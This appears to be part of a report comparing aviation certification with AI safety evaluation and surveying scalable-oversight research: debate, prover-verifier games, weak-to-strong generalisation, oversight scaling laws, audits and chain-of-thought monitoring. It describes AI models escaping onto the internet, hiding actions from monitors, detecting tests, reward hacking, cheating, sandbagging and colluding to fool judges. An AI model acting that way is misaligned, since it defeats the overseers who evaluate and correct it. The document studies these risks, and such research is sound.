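The biggest difference is that an aviation authority can refuse approval, and an airliner cannot carry passengers without it. At OpenAI, the company's own executives hold the vetoes, and an evaluator's main sanction is an unfavourable report. After an agent got onto the internet in September, OpenAI paused training until 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that three weeks after training resumed, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, and OpenAI did not need them to.

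Companies do sometimes block their own releases. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. But a company loses out by withholding a model, and OpenAI complains that it accepts such losses without knowing whether its competitors take similar precautions. The latest proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

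### When the product reacts to being examined

All of this evidence has a weakness that engineers had little reason to consider when DO-178C was written. An AI system could detect that it is being tested and behave differently in service, which an ordinary flight-control program doesn't do. The FAA's roadmap tells engineers to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", mainly to keep the designer responsible for it. That is sensible advice for a runway detector, but treating a system as an algorithm doesn't rule out this weakness.

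Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software, so an inspector with the source code and enough time could have found the relevant part. If a neural network learned the same behaviour in training, there would be no such code to read, and the developers might not know about the behaviour. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set a level of recognition at which training must stop.

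The objection damages some kinds of evidence much more than others. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI is a useful example, because it sets out to examine four separate claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

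A model that recognises tests could make the second claim look true when it is false. The third is a service record, which such a model could deliberately keep clean. The fourth depends on the model continuing to reason where monitors can see it. The first is different because it concerns what people and their tools did. Apollo can inspect the training tasks and the programs that scored them. Provided that the model could not alter the records, it cannot change a past reward by behaving well during the assessment.

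The best reply to the objection is that process evidence still covers the people and tools that make the model, and many failures start with them. For example, under OpenAI's guidelines, the programs that score a model should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. An auditor can check this by reading the scoring program, which is ordinary code. An auditor can also learn from records that a team ignored an alert, or skipped a review because a release was late.

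The reply is a good argument for keeping records and letting outsiders read them, but a much weaker argument that the model is safe. Even if no task rewarded subversion on purpose, the model may have found a way to score well that its developers never noticed, and reviewers can't tell from a clean record of the rewards what the model learned from them. Under DO-178C, a careful process doesn't guarantee a safe product either, but reviewers can partly make up for this by reading the code and testing the program, which isn't trying to pass as a model might be.

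The reply also depends on people being in charge of the process. OpenAI recommends using AI agents alongside human review to find and repair faulty training tasks, and it already uses its strongest models to test its defences. Under DO-178C, such agents would need to be qualified as tools unless people checked their work. If an earlier model cleaned the data, wrote the scoring programs and summarised the records for the auditor, the process evidence would be only as trustworthy as that model.

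## Experiments with overseers weaker than the AI they judge

Records and test results leave many questions about a large AI model unanswered, so people will sometimes have to rely on the model's own arguments. Researchers have studied how well this works when the judge is weaker than the model. They choose questions with known answers, let a stronger system argue to a judge who would struggle to answer alone, and count how often the judge is right. They call the general problem of overseeing a stronger system *scalable oversight*.

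In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an encouraging early result. People who discussed hard questions with an unreliable chatbot did much better than the chatbot alone or than they did without it. But nobody had told the chatbot to mislead them, whereas in many later experiments somebody argues for a wrong answer on purpose.

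### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposing answers and could show the judge short quotes that the software had verified. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. For comparison, in a setup called *consultancy*, other judges questioned a single expert, whom the researchers had told to defend the wrong answer half the time.

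Judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. They were very unlikely to have guessed the answers, because the stories were fiction and most judges gave the two answers close to even odds at the start.

The honest debater had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence in 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts in debates, while the expert had obscured the evidence in 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts in consultancies. More skilful experts should therefore make debate better and consultancy worse. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

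Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved debates between AI models, partly by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. People who judged these debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. AI judges were right 76, 54 and 48 per cent of the time in the same three conditions. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did.

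This supports the main assumption behind debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But both debaters could quote from a text that contained the answer, which made lies unusually easy to refute.

### Why hiding a text is only a stand-in

A judge who has not read a story can understand any passage she is shown, and one line of dialogue may settle a question such as whether the captain knew about the leak. A judge who lacks ability could have every page of a long proof and still not know whether step 40 follows from step 39. Nor can software confirm for her that an argument is sound, as it can confirm that a quote is genuine.

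In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call a judge "artificially" limited if it cannot read the text the debaters see. They expect very capable AI systems to differ from people in mathematics, logic, creativity and knowledge, and not only in access to text. They tested nine sets of questions, and in six of them the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models.

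Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A better comparison is with a judge who answers alone. Debate helped when the researchers had hidden an article from the judge, although giving the judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges a small advantage or none.

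Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge then believed the consultant as often when it was wrong as when it was right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people usually use AI systems this way, with one model giving an answer and one person deciding whether to accept it. When the researchers added an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

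### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic (another copy of that model) said whether it agreed and argued its case. The critic did not have to defend a position it thought was false. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct.

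The researchers scored the judges by how well they identified both right and wrong solutions. In three of the five pairs of models, judges scored 14 to 16 points higher out of 100 with debate than with consultancy, though one of these gains fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. In the other two pairs, debate made no clear difference. Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it.

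Most of the benefit came from the critic's first argument, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A useful critic might give the judge an input that makes the program fail, or point to an example that the puzzle solution contradicts. The judge can check such evidence even if it couldn't have found it, as with Cole's factors.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The rule would also be hard to apply to a system far more capable than its judges, because testing whether a critic is better than the judge requires questions with known answers, and people may have none at the level where they need help.

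### People judging unfamiliar subjects

Two studies tested people who already had beliefs about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 and judges who already disagreed about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. They recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about their subject. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to three turns of 100 words each.

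The share of human judges who chose the right statement rose from 41 per cent before the debate to 58 per cent after it. In the consultancy experiment, the share fell from 51 to 49 per cent. The table compares these results with those of the earlier studies.

| Study | Judges | What they lacked | Correct without help | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | A story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
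| Khan and colleagues | People | A story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | A story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Specialist knowledge | 41% | 49% | 58% |

The 16-point improvement in the last row is substantial, but the judges still did only slightly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, where accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent. Their own statistical test does not support this claim (p = 1.0).

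Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. These mixed results matter because companies would like to use AI judges, which are cheaper and faster than people, for most of the judging.

Using several human judges helped more. Group accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent when their votes had different weights. But discussion could do harm on panels of similar judges, because those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed on mixed panels.

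### Training a model to win debates

In all these experiments, the models argued as instructed but were not trained on the verdicts. Such training is riskier because a model rewarded for convincing a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. In ordinary training, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When they added a critic that earned rewards for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when a program checked the answers against the correct ones.

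The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The researchers stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless somebody restricts it, but they admit that a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated mistake.

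The experiment is good evidence that an opponent can slow reward hacking. But Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the model it was judging was only moderately better. A judge who could solve none of them would be much less likely to notice that both sides were wrong.

### AI systems that out-persuade experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that humans will judge stronger systems reliably. In its experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000.

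People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters moved this rating by about 8 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it by almost 5 points more. Coaching based on the AI's conversations did not eliminate this difference. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

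The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. People were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

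The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That fading would do little to protect oversight, because a judge who approves a system will usually do so soon after hearing its case.

These people were not judges, though. Nobody asked them to find a correct answer, many of the questions had none, and no opponent answered the AI. The study is therefore a strong argument against relying on a single system's account of itself, as is Khan and colleagues' finding that persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. It is a weaker argument against debate, where a second system of equal skill can challenge false claims. However, debate depends on the opponent making those challenges, and two copies of a dishonest model might cooperate instead.

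Limiting how much a system can write seems sensible in either arrangement. It would have removed the AI's advantage here, and it restrained the critics in the training experiment. However, a limit could also exclude true explanations that are long.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check each solution got worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

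The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that do.
3. The verifier starts again with the prover's new solutions added to its training examples, and the prover then tries to convince this better verifier.

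Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge, although the training used no human opinions about readability. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into an easily checked form.

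The method worked with verifiers whose initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover ended up weak, with solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check the work. Their method also required problems with known answers, and they tested the verifier only against sneaky provers about as capable as the helpful one.

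Even complete success would show only that the answers are correct. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, which lets a reader check whether it is correct, from an explanation of how the model reached it. Using a translator makes this separation explicit, because a different model from the one that solved the problem writes the text people read.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

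Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model has to copy its teacher's mistakes. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, the experiment uses three models. A small model learns a task from correct answers. A large model then learns from the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. Another copy of the large model learns from correct answers, to show what it could have achieved. The result is a fraction called the *performance gap recovered*:

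(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling model 80, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the gap.

Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, when trained on answers from a model at about GPT-2's level, could do nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. To get this result, they encouraged GPT-4 during training to keep its own confident answers when these differed from the weaker model's. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal in earlier training, so the weaker model's answers may only have had to show it which task to do.

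On an image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the performance gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher got weaker. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the main limits are the weak teacher and the training objective. A student trained for too long also starts to reproduce the teacher's errors.

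We can learn little about dishonesty from these experiments, because the students had no reason to hide what they knew. A student that understood its teacher well could instead learn to give the answers the teacher would approve of, even where the teacher is mistaken. The teacher could not detect this, and the formula would not help, because calculating it requires the correct answers.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

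Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of the gap directly. They had many AI models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

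1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points lower should therefore win about one time in eleven. However, the rules of a game can favour one side, and extra general ability may help one role more than the other. Engels and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each role and used the curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the system was 400 points above the overseer in *general* ability:

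| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate, with a judge choosing between two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

By this estimate, debate hardly helps the judge at this gap in ability. It looks far better than the rest, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

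The estimates already allow for overseeing in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Whether stages help depends on the game. If the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage that cancels the gap in ability, a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer has a net advantage of 200 points in each and wins 76 per cent of the time, so both steps succeed about 58 per cent of the time. With three steps, the figure falls to 56 per cent because there are more chances to fail. If the rules favour neither side, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and two steps both succeed only 6 per cent of the time.

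The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes that every model that passes a check is safe as the next overseer. If one dishonest model passed, it could approve all its successors. The games are also simple, and the models acted deceptively only because the instructions told them to. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for real systems, but they show that a method can work well when the gap is small and fail when it is larger.

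### Examining the reasoning itself

Judges in the experiments above look mainly at answers and arguments, but other researchers have tried to find out what goal a model is pursuing. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the secret goal of exploiting supposed quirks in the program that scored its answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal.

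Three teams found it. They could examine the model's parameters and search its training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. This supports giving evaluators the kind of access that Apollo and the others have negotiated with OpenAI. But the auditors knew there was something to find, and they were not clearly less capable than the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a related contest in which auditors could not reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed.

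A less laborious way to look for bad aims is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. This can let a weaker overseer catch a stronger system. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a more capable model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The model often wrote plainly what it was about to do, and GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read this reasoning, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the actions.

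The written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. The same year, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

Reading the chain of thought works best when a model cannot do the task without writing its reasoning down. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) used more than 30,000 questions to measure how much models can do without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 could answer about half the questions that take a person a little over three minutes. The length of task that models can handle this way has doubled roughly every year, and Gould and Ward's median forecast is that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030, though they stress the uncertainty. Today's models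 still need to write out their reasoning for long tasks, which gives an overseer something to read. But deciding to slant one answer in a report might take much less than three minutes of thought, so a model might do it without writing down that reasoning.

Models can also often tell when somebody is testing them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a thousand prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it.

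An AI can easily recognise a debate experiment, because it has fixed rounds, two set answers and instructions that describe the game. The AI could then argue honestly whenever it suspected that researchers had the answer key. The judge's accuracy in the experiment would then be weak evidence of its accuracy on questions for which nobody has the answer.
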